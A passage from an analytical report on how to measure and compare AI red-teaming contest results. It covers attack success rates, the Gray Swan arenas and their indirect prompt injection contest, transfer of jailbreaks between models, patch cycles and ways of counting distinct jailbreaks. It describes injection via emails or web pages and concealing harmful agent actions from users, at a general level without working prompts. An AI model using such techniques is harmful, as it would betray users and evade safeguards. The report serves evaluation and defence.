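An organiser can also get more finds by lowering the standard for success. Anthropic, for example, counted attacks that worked on six or more questions, which gave it 13 finds on the last-generation system, where only four attacks had worked on all eight. But a defence might be better at stopping attacks that work on six questions and no better at stopping those that work on all eight, which worry Anthropic most.

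## Public competitions that rank models

Teams in the SaTML and Microsoft contests attacked defences built for the occasion. In public arenas, anyone can sign up to attack commercial AI models for prize money, and the organisers rank the models by how often the attacks succeed. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such contests are useful because real attackers keep adapting to particular targets. A fixed set of test prompts therefore soon stops being informative, according to CAISI, while people competing for money adapt too.

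Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has hosted the largest of these contests in its Arena. It reported 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes for its first competition, in autumn 2024.

### How an arena works

A participant in an arena goes through roughly these steps:

1. They choose a behaviour from a list. Each one describes something an AI agent must not do, such as a medical clerk agent revealing another patient's records.
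2. They choose a model, which appears under a code name, and try to bring the behaviour about. The agent has simulated tools, so nobody's real records are at risk.
3. An automated judge tells them almost immediately whether the attempt counts. If they disagree, they can ask a human to review it.
4. Each success earns points on a leaderboard of participants, and the organisers use the same data to rank the models.

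The code names partly hide the models' identities from participants. Without them, people might concentrate their attacks on a famous company's model or avoid one with a reputation for strength.

Participants direct their effort according to the prizes. The largest contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided $171,800 into several pots. The biggest, $86,000, went to those who broke the most combinations of model and behaviour, with ties decided by speed. Another $45,000 was shared equally among successes, regardless of model. The first person to break a given model on all of a week's new behaviours won $300. Participants could score only once for each behaviour on each model, had to write every attack by hand, and couldn't share successful attacks until 30 days after the event.

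### The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored that contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The 44 behaviours they tried to elicit included leaking private data, pursuing forbidden goals, giving out prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. Participants elicited every behaviour from every model.

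The break rate was 100% for all 22 models, so it couldn't rank them, but the attack success rate (ASR) could. Gray Swan (2025) published the ASR figures and the average number of chats per success.

| Model | Chats | Successes | ASR | Chats per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 41 |
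| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 15 |

The last column is a crude measure of effort. A success on the strongest model took more than four times as many chats as one on the weakest, including chats by people who never succeeded.

Break rates saturate because participants make so many attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) received about 2,500 chats per behaviour, and attacks on it succeeded in 1.47% of chats on average. At that rate, at least one success per behaviour is practically certain. At a tenth of that rate, the probability of a break would still be about 97%. A behaviour would have an even chance of surviving if about one chat in 3,600 succeeded. In a contest of this size, a 100% break rate mainly shows that no behaviour was close to unbreakable.

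Unlike the break rate, the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't saturate as attempts accumulate, because extra attempts add to both the successes and the total. If every attempt had the same chance of success, more attempts would only make the estimate more precise. In a smaller contest, the break rate can still vary between models, and it then provides information that ASR doesn't.

### The indirect prompt injection competition

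In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest devoted to these attacks, with a $40,000 prize pool. In the contest, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through screenshots. The reported results cover 37 of these scenarios because the organisers excluded four pilots.

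An attack usually had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by matching its tool calls against a target. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on concealment and any other criteria for that scenario, and the attack passed if the scores were high enough. The concealment criterion was meant to ensure that a user who read only the final message wouldn't notice anything wrong. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.

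Participants succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 chats, and no model withstood them. ASR varied 17-fold:

| Model | ASR | Chats per success (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |

The other eight models fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4, two of Amazon's Nova models and three open-weight models. The Claude and GPT families had notably lower rates than the rest. General capability explained little of the ranking, since Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

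Participants in this competition broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37, so break rates had not saturated. Opus received about 12,000 chats, or around 324 per scenario if evenly spread. If every scenario had been equally hard, a 0.5% attack success rate would have produced successes in about 30. The successes were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, so an attacker's chances against Opus depended heavily on what they wanted it to do.

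The judging rules affected the size of the gaps. Agents running on Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second judge, which gives an ASR of 8.5%. For Opus, 24% of harmful actions passed the second judge, so its ASR of 0.5% implies harmful actions in about 2% of chats. Ranking on actions alone would show a gap of about eightfold between the two models, compared with about 17-fold on ASR. These figures are approximate because a few scenarios used only one judge. The concealment requirement makes sense for attacks that have to go unnoticed for a while, but not for a leak that does its damage at once.

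The ranked models also lacked some of their usual protection. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters and classifiers they run by default, and disabled extended reasoning on most of the models. Attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

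Staff of several companies with models in the contest co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition. The code names and the programmatic judge limit the scope for favouritism, but outsiders can't check the full results because only the two government institutes have received all the data.

### Did some models simply get more attention?

Most models in the contest had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers. They conclude that the ranking reflects differences between the models rather than uneven attention from attackers.

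A 17-fold difference in attack success rate (ASR) can't come from one model having 20% more attackers than another. But because the models had similar numbers of attackers, the contest is a weak test of whether the attention a model gets affects its ASR, and a head count doesn't measure the attackers' skill or the time they spent. The average participant tried only about four of the 13 models, so two models with about 145 attackers each could have had few attackers in common.

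### A few people do most of the breaking

In the same contest, the 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% each of the chats, submissions and successes. In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan listed ten people with between 835 and 924 unique successes each. These ten, about 0.5% of participants, produced at least 14% of all successes.

This kind of skew predates the arenas. In 2022, Anthropic paid about 300 crowd workers to try to get harmful answers from chat models of several sizes, with different kinds of safety training. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks. The study was also an early comparison of models. Those trained on human ratings of their answers became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend.

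In 2023, the DEF CON hacker conference spread the effort more evenly among participants by having more than 2,200 people attack eight models in 50-minute sessions. A time limit prevents a few persistent people from dominating the data, but it leaves out any attack that takes days to develop.

A ten-day contest run by HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box in September 2025 shows how much the need for skill depends on the target. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the contest's logs. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. The 11 challenges mostly involved getting protected data out of a chatbot. About 98% of active players completed the introductory challenge, but only 34% completed the last.

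The 98% is inflated because "active" meant having solved at least one challenge, which excludes anyone who tried the introductory challenge, failed and gave up. The reported median time to a first solve, about 19 minutes from the first launch of a challenge, is too short because it also leaves these people out.

Of the 217 active players, 170 started the last challenge and 74 solved it, so 44% of those who tried succeeded. Of the 124 players with at least ten solves overall, 73 solved it, compared with one of the other 93. Almost any group of participants will get about the same result on an easy target, but the result on a hard one depends on whether the few people who can break it take part. The top places in a model ranking therefore depend most on a handful of people.

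### What the success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) can vary several-fold depending on its denominator. Gray Swan divided the successes in its 2025 challenge by the number of chats, which works out to 3.5% across all models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divided the same successes by the number of user sessions and reported an average of 12.7%. A session seems to have contained three or four chats on average.

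The injection contest has a similar split between chats and submissions. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Successes were 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The rate per submission depends partly on how well people recognise a success. The rate per chat counts every exploratory message as a failure, so attackers who study an agent first make the model look more robust.

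The rates per chat in the two contests are nearly the same, so the difference between the 12.7% from 2025 and the 3.2% from the later contest doesn't show that models became four times harder to break. The per-chat rates don't measure progress either, because the tasks, models and criteria all changed.

A model's ASR also depends on how a competition treats duplicates and repeated successes. Dziemian and colleagues removed attacks with identical text aimed at the same model and scenario, but counted an attack with one word changed as new. They judged each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when rerun on the same model. In the 2025 challenge, repeating a success earned no points, so participants had no reason to do it. Such a rule lowers a model's ASR, as in the example of Systems A and B.

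### Free choice of targets

Participants in both contests chose which models and scenarios to attack, so one model may have drawn more skilled attackers than another. Suppose experts succeed in 5% of chats and novices in 0.5%, whichever of two models they attack. If experts account for 80% of chats with the first model and 20% with the second, the ASRs are 4.1% and 1.4%, almost a threefold difference even though the models are equally robust.

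The prize rules could produce such a split. When every success earns the same share of a pot, it makes sense to collect easy successes on the weakest models and ignore the rest. Code names don't prevent this for long, since a few tries are often enough to tell which models are weak. This wouldn't distort ASR if experts and novices did it equally, but experts probably find the weak models sooner, which would raise those models' ASR and exaggerate the gaps between models. If experts instead leave the easy models to beginners and compete for the hard ones, the gaps shrink.

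The 2025 challenge counted only one success per person, model and behaviour, which limited how far participants could raise their scores by repeating the same success. The top five participants all finished with 924 successes, equal to 21 models times 44 behaviours, so they had probably broken everything that counted on the leaderboard and could be separated only by speed. Results from people who attack every model are the best available basis for comparing models, and Gray Swan could have published a second ranking based on those results alone.

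For the later contest, the organisers gave the models random code names, generated separately for each participant, and listed them alphabetically by code name, so the default choice was random. This removes the bias from people starting at the top of the list, but not the bias from people moving on to models they find easier.

Models can also face different targets or enter at different times. Three models in the injection contest couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly on those, with an ASR of 16.2% against 8.9% for tool use. Without them it would still have ranked last, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave. In the 2025 challenge, OpenAI's o3 was added near the end, when participants already had practised attacks. This may have inflated its ASR, according to the paper.

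A fairer average would give each scenario's attack success rate equal weight and include only scenarios that all the models faced. It would still depend on which people attacked which models, and only randomly assigning attackers to models would fix that.

### Ties and the width of the intervals

League tables give every model its own rank, even when the differences are tiny. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3, o1 and GPT-4.5 ranked fourth to eighth, but their attack success rates were all between 2.41% and 2.58%, so it would be more accurate to call them tied.

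Ordinary confidence intervals make such ties look less common than they are. For tool-use scenarios in the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82% (95% interval 4.68% to 4.96%). Calculating an interval this narrow requires treating nearly every chat as an independent trial, although 50 people produced most of the data.

A bootstrap by participant, like the one Anthropic ran on its survey respondents, accounts for this. It repeatedly draws participants at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates each model's ASR and rank from all the chats of the participants drawn.

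If 100 people each send a model 100 chats, and five of them succeed 20 times each while the rest never do, the attack success rate is 1%. Treating the 10,000 chats as independent gives a confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. Resampling people gives about 0.2% to 2.0%, because a resample might draw the five successful people only once in total, or ten times.

If intervals in the real contest were even half as wide as that relative to the estimates, the order of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) would be uncertain, but the gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly remain. The organisers could also report how often one model in any pair ranked above the other across the resamples, which would be easier for readers to use than overlapping intervals.

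Dziemian and colleagues suggest that future contests bootstrap over repeated runs of each attack instead. That would account for randomness in the model's answers but not for the small number of attackers. Neither version corrects for skilled attackers choosing some models over others, because every resample reflects those choices.

### The Arena since October 2026

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a new injection contest and $300,000 in prizes, its largest prize pool so far. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, said that the public Arena offers only guardrailed versions of models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). If those guardrails include the filters that vendors had switched off in the previous injection contest, the new attack success rates will be measured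 on models closer to those customers use, but they won't be comparable with the old rates. Versions without guardrails are available only in some private arenas, to vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

The new rules also require a human to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't. These rules should keep the results a measure of human effort, though they will be harder to enforce than the old rule that people write every attack themselves.

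Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In the 2024 contest, a clever red-teamer could usually jailbreak even the stronger models within about a day, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new Arena tries to bring in newcomers with training certificates and beginner challenges that stay open between competitions.

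Fewer experts or more beginners would lower the success rate per chat, even if the models stayed the same. Gray Swan could measure this effect by including the same open-weight model in every contest, with the same settings and some of the same scenarios. If the success rate on that model fell from one year to the next, the participants had probably become weaker attackers, and the organisers could adjust the other models' rates accordingly.

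## Learning, shared techniques and patching during a campaign

A constant hazard implies that each hour of red-teaming has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it. In a real campaign, work done in one hour changes the chance of success in later hours. Suppose a specialist spends 20 hours developing a technique that gets past Model A's safeguards, then uses it to get past Model B's in one hour. Had she started with B, she would probably have spent about 20 hours on B and one on A. Judged by hours alone, A looks 20 times as robust as B, but the two may be equally robust.

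Four processes make the hours depend on one another:

- A participant improves. They learn how the target refuses and which ideas are hopeless, so their hazard rate rises.
- A technique moves from one model to another. This is a form of spillover, meaning that knowledge gained on one target, or by one participant, makes another target easier to break.
- Participants share or copy. One discovery then produces many successes, and a campaign with 50 people may contain only a few people's ideas.
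- The defender patches. A working technique stops working, and the hazard drops.

Practice can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attack takes. In Microsoft's email contest, teams needed about a third as many attempts on the second task as on the first. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* argues that sustained work with the same outside testers lets them build expertise and uncover more complex flaws. That is a good reason to keep the same testers when the aim is to find weaknesses, but their growing expertise makes their times on successive models harder to compare.

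### How far attacks travel between models

Dziemian and colleagues measured how well attacks from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest transferred between models. They reran up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, on the contest's 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, transferred best.

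| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a more fundamental weakness, which other models share. This is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the 44 successful attacks on Opus all come from just 13 of the 37 scenarios. If those were the easiest scenarios, attacks on them would do well against any model. Second, the "source" is a model that the attack broke, which isn't necessarily the one it was developed on. Someone could have refined an attack on several weaker models before trying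 it on Opus, so we would expect it to work on them too.

Attacks taken from other models rarely worked on Opus. About 2.5% of all the attacks, or roughly 67, succeeded against it. At least half of the 44 that had already broken Opus worked again, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 succeeded, or less than 2%. Practice on weak models therefore provides few ready-made attacks on the strongest one, while an attack that works on the strongest may quickly work on the rest. An organiser who times attacks on several models should randomise the order for each participant. Otherwise, the times for the weaker models will depend on who has already broken the strongest.

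The contest also shows that many successful attacks can come from a few ideas. The researchers grouped attacks with nearly identical wording and found five groups that each spanned at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 attacks by one person, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the other groups also had a single author each. The fifth had nine authors, who may have copied one another or already known the same technique.

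### What a straight line shows about exhaustion

For every model in the contest, the cumulative number of successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. There was therefore no sign that participants were running out of ideas, which should have made each success take more attempts than the last. The models' ranking also stayed largely the same throughout, so a shorter contest would probably have produced a similar order.

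The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and one other model became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a technique they had found. Sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many models.

The straight lines show that successes didn't become rarer per attempt within about three weeks, but participants may still have been running out of new techniques. A participant who reuses one template in ten scenarios adds ten successes with one idea. The organisers also added scenarios in a second main wave, which gave people new and possibly easy targets when few of the old ones may have been left. If participants spent longer thinking about each attempt as the contest went on, successes per hour would have fallen even though successes per attempt stayed the same. Plotting the number of scenarios broken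 against hours worked would be a better test of exhaustion.

### Finding and fixing in rounds

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute probed again. The teams met roughly weekly through the two launches that summer, and OpenAI says the collaboration is ongoing and not tied to any one launch.

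The institute's testers could read the safety monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, and OpenAI switched off account bans for them. They wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, for example where harmful content could get in or out without triggering moderation. Others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes OpenAI as reporting seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, all of which the company patched before release.

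*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique of that launch, says that after the fixes "it's unclear how hard it is to find vulnerabilities". The institute later gave a partial answer, judging that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that, by the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. If bans had been enabled, the attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

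This is fairly good evidence of improvement, especially since the testers knew the system much better by the end. But OpenAI's post doesn't include the time they spent on each round, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The safeguards may also have become particularly good at stopping this team's favourite methods, in which case new testers with other ideas might find them easier to break.

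The two organisations still work this way. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies says his team shares its results with companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

### Which version a total of hours rates

OpenAI's post also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns. A total like this shows how much work the company commissioned, but it doesn't measure how hard any particular version is to break. Suppose a developer patches its system twice during a campaign:

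| Version | Hours of red-teaming | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 |
| 3 (released) | 100 | 0 |

The developer could truthfully report 1,000 hours of red-teaming and no jailbreak in version 3, the final version. But only 100 of those hours were spent on version 3, and under the constant-hazard rule they support a lower bound of only 33 hours on the mean time to first jailbreak. On version 1, red-teamers found a jailbreak every 120 hours on average. The data don't show that version 3 is better than version 1, though it may well be.

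Red-teaming hours spent on version 1 can't simply be added to those spent on version 3, because testers spent them on whatever worked against version 1. Once they had a working jailbreak, they had less reason to look for a harder one that might also beat version 3. The earlier hours would count towards version 3 if testers had found nothing in them and version 3 blocked everything version 1 did, but a developer would struggle to prove the second condition. Evidence from before a small filter fix is probably still relevant to the new version, but a new architecture needs to be tested separately. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, government testing of several iterations of Anthropic's classifiers led to both targeted filter improvements and changes of architecture.

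### What replaying old jailbreaks establishes

A regression test reruns known jailbreaks on a new version of a model to check that they no longer work. It takes little effort and catches cases where retraining has undone an earlier fix, which is a common problem. It doesn't measure how long someone would need to find a new jailbreak.

When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, it found no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks it replayed. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks led to qualifying exploits on its benchmark. But OpenAI found more jailbreaks when it searched for new techniques.

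Replays can also mislead in comparisons between models. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it explains part of the gap between them and Astra. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. This tests whether Astra's resistance generalises to another attacker's existing prompts, but not whether it holds against attacks adapted to Astra. OpenAI therefore also ran held-out attackers that could adjust to the model's answers over several turns, and Astra again did better than its predecessors.

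A patch can look effective by chance when it isn't. In the injection contest, many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the unchanged model. If a jailbreak works half the time and the developer replays it once, there is a 50% chance that it will seem fixed even if the patch did nothing. Five replays reduce that chance to about 3%.

### Reliability growth models

Software engineers have long modelled testing in which every find leads to a fix. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, use one of the best-known models, by Goel and Okumoto. It gives the expected number of faults found by time *t* as

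*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *a* is the expected number of faults that unlimited testing would find, and *b* is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. As developers remove the faults that testers find, fewer remain, so the overall rate of discovery falls. At time *t*, that rate is *ab*e^(−*bt*).

Suppose red-teamers work for 100 hours and find jailbreaks at hours 2, 6, 11, 18, 27, 40, 56 and 80, and the developer patches each one immediately. The red-teamers find four jailbreaks in the first 25 hours and only one in the last 25.

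1. The best-fitting *b* satisfies 1/*b* = (average find time) + *T*/(e^(*bT*) − 1), where *T* is the total time. The average find time is 30 hours and *T* is 100, which gives *b* ≈ 0.027 per hour.
2. The best-fitting *a* is the number of finds divided by 1 − e^(−*bT*), or 8/0.93 ≈ 8.6. On average, about 0.6 jailbreaks remain.
3. The rate of finds has fallen from one per 4.4 hours at the start to one per 63 hours at the end.

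Eight jailbreaks in 100 hours is an average of 12.5 hours each. If the fitted model is right, this average greatly understates the robustness of the final version. But eight jailbreaks are too few to establish that the model is right. At the 95% level, the data are also consistent with a total of more than 100 jailbreaks and a discovery rate that has hardly fallen. In that case, the next 100 hours would produce seven or eight more, whereas the best fit predicts about 0.6.

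The model can be overconfident even with plenty of data. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied it to a software project with 397 recorded faults, updating the estimate as testing went on. Under the prices they assumed for testing and for faults, releasing the software when the model first recommended it would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time. They question whether failure times alone are enough to predict future failures.

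Haque and Ahmad (2021), in *An SRGM Considering Mutual Fault Dependency*, mention two versions of the model that relax some of its assumptions. In one, the rate at which testers find faults first rises as they learn. In the other, testers can find some faults only after finding others. Both seem relevant to layered safeguards, since an attacker may learn little about the output classifier until they get past the input classifier.

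The assumption that each fix removes exactly one fault fits jailbreaks worst. A software flaw has a location in the code, and correcting it usually removes it for every input. In July 2025, for instance, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack on the model, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Fixing the software flaws should block that combined attack however the hijacking prompt is worded.

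A classifier or a model's refusal training has no single place where a jailbreak can be corrected. The developer instead retrains on examples of the jailbreak, which changes how the system responds to similar inputs. If the patch is too narrow, a reworded version still works. A broader patch may block related jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, but it may also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. One patch could therefore remove none of the remaining jailbreaks or twenty of them, and a new model or product feature could add more. Narrow patches could explain the repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that Penligent describes, though the testers may also have been getting better.

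### Keeping the effects apart

The simplest remedy is for the organiser to keep the target unchanged for an agreed number of hours and hold back any patches until the end. This has few drawbacks before release. After release, a developer can't leave a serious jailbreak open for the sake of a measurement, so it should record which version received each query and restart the count of hours after every change.

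Bringing in new testers for each version, as in the second phase of Microsoft's email contest, removes most of the effect of what testers learned on the previous version. Having both newcomers and returning testers attack the same frozen version would be even more informative. If newcomers took 20 hours on average to break it and returning testers took five, the fourfold difference would be a rough estimate of how much prior knowledge helps, provided the groups were otherwise equally skilled. The newcomers' time is closer to what a first-time attacker would need, and the returning testers' time is closer to what a persistent attacker would need.

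Organisers can limit copying by restricting what participants publish, as Gray Swan did with its 30-day embargo. They should also log the date when any relevant technique becomes public, because an attack that took a specialist days to invent may then take others minutes. Asking participants where each successful idea came from would also help, though they may not remember or want to say.

With those records, analysts can estimate the hazard separately for each version and period, and compare models over the same dates. GPT-5.1 joined the injection contest late, so it would be fairest to compare it with the other models' results from the second main wave alone.

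## Counting distinct jailbreaks

One idea can produce many successful prompts, as it did in Gray Swan's injection contest, so the number of successes is a poor measure of how many ways past the safeguards exist. Developers deciding what to fix and analysts estimating how many jailbreaks remain both need a count of distinct jailbreaks. That count depends on the criteria for treating two jailbreaks as the same.

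| Unit | Two successes are the same if they | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | have identical text | Calculating attack success rates, replaying old attacks |
| Template | share most of their wording, with a few details swapped | Spotting copying and reuse |
| Tactic | use the same kind of trick, such as a fictional setting | Finding approaches that red-teamers haven't tried |
| Underlying weakness | stop working after the same fix | Estimating how much repair work remains |

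These units don't nest neatly, because several tactics may exploit the same weakness, and a single tactic may get past refusal training in one case and a classifier in another.

### Removing copies

To remove exact copies, an organiser computes a hash of each prompt and keeps one prompt per hash. A hash is a short string that changes completely if any character in the prompt changes. In the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed copies only within each combination of model and scenario, so a prompt that worked on nine models in one scenario counted nine times. This suits a success rate, because each model is a separate test, but it overstates the number of distinct ideas.

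Organisers can identify near-duplicate prompts by measuring how many sequences of five consecutive words they share. A 100-word prompt contains 96 such sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of the 101 distinct sequences they contain between them, or 90%. An organiser who merges prompts with more than 80% overlap would count them as one. A translation of the same prompt shares no sequences with the original, so it would count as new.

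### Clustering and the similarity threshold

Text embeddings can identify prompts that are rewordings of each other. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The organiser links every pair of prompts whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and counts each connected group as one cluster.

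Suppose six successful prompts, A to F, have these pairwise similarities: A–B 0.95, E–F 0.92, B–C 0.85, C–D 0.75, A–C 0.65 and D–E 0.55. All other pairs are below 0.5.

| Threshold | Clusters | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| 0.9 | AB, C, D, EF | 4 |
| 0.8 | ABC, D, EF | 3 |
| 0.7 | ABCD, EF | 2 |
| 0.5 | ABCDEF | 1 |

The same six prompts can count as anywhere from one to six jailbreaks, depending on how they are grouped. Linking similar prompts also creates chains. At a threshold of 0.8, prompts A and C are grouped together because both resemble B, although the similarity between A and C is only 0.65.

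Dziemian and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.8 to find five clusters of near-identical attacks, or universal templates, which contain 117 of the contest's attacks. The contest had more than five distinct attacks, because they left out every template that worked in only one or two scenarios. The threshold matters more for some clusters than for others. One cluster of six attacks had an average similarity of 0.991 and would stay whole even at a threshold of 0.95. Two others averaged about 0.83, and a slightly higher threshold would probably start to split them.

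Embeddings reflect a prompt's subject as well as its trick, so clustering may group together two different tricks for deleting the same email, or separate one trick applied to an email and to a piece of code. Organisers should therefore check a sample of clusters by hand and report the count at several thresholds.

### Labelling by tactic

A language model can instead label each attack with the tactics it uses. For the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues built the list of tactics from the attacks themselves:

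1. A language model tagged each attack with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters.
3. A language model named each cluster after reading ten examples from it, and a stronger one condensed the names into a short list.
4. The researchers checked the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies, which they then assigned back to all the attempts.

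Attempts used four strategies on average, and 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The strategy labels may be too broad to separate effective attacks from ineffective ones. The most common strategy, giving a plausible reason for the harmful action, applied to about half of all attempts. Some participants also made many attempts with a single strategy, which can skew its success rate. The researchers saw no clear way to deduplicate these attempts and left them in.

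Red-teamers can also label their own attacks, and have the advantage of knowing what they were trying to do. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, released 537 jailbreaks from a comparison of human and automated attacks at the data company Scale AI. Each jailbreak is a conversation, and together they contain 2,912 prompts, so counting prompts would inflate the total more than fivefold. The red-teamers assigned each jailbreak to one of seven tactics, from a catalogue that Scale developed over dozens of commercial projects.

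In Li and colleagues' study, each jailbreak was labelled with one dominant tactic out of seven, even if it combined several. One of the seven is asking directly for the harmful content. Three tactics worked on every defence, which Li and colleagues think suggests shared vulnerabilities. But with only seven broad categories, some would probably work on every defence even if the defences had quite different flaws.

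An earlier project produced a far longer catalogue from ordinary chatbot logs. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts. They then had GPT-4 label 16,854 prompts, allowing it to propose new tactics. Clustering reduced its 105,438 labels to 5,688 tactics, about 800 times as many as in Scale AI's catalogue. Most of that gap must come from how finely each project divided tactics.

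Jiang and colleagues also found more distinct tactics in the logs than in attacks from automated methods, but the log sample was much larger. One automated method contributed 400 prompts, which contained 162 tactics. Larger samples nearly always contain more distinct tactics, so a fair comparison would also draw 400 prompts from the logs.

The project also proposed a success rate that rewards variety. It averages how often a method finds at least one, two, three, four and five unique successful attacks in 30 tries. A method that always finds one attack and never a second scores 20%. Against Vicuna-7B, an older open model, a method called AutoDAN had an ordinary success rate of 89.3% but scored only 19.4% on the new measure. WildTeaming, which combines the mined tactics into new attacks, had an ordinary success rate of 93.1% and scored 88.1% on the new measure.

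### Grouping by patch

The most useful count for a developer is the number of separate fixes it needs. In principle, it could find this number by experiment:

1. Rerun each successful jailbreak several times on the unchanged system and drop any that no longer work.
2. Patch the system against one jailbreak, without training on the others.
3. Rerun the rest. Those that stop working belong to the same group as the patched one.
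4. Patch against a jailbreak that still works, and repeat until none does.

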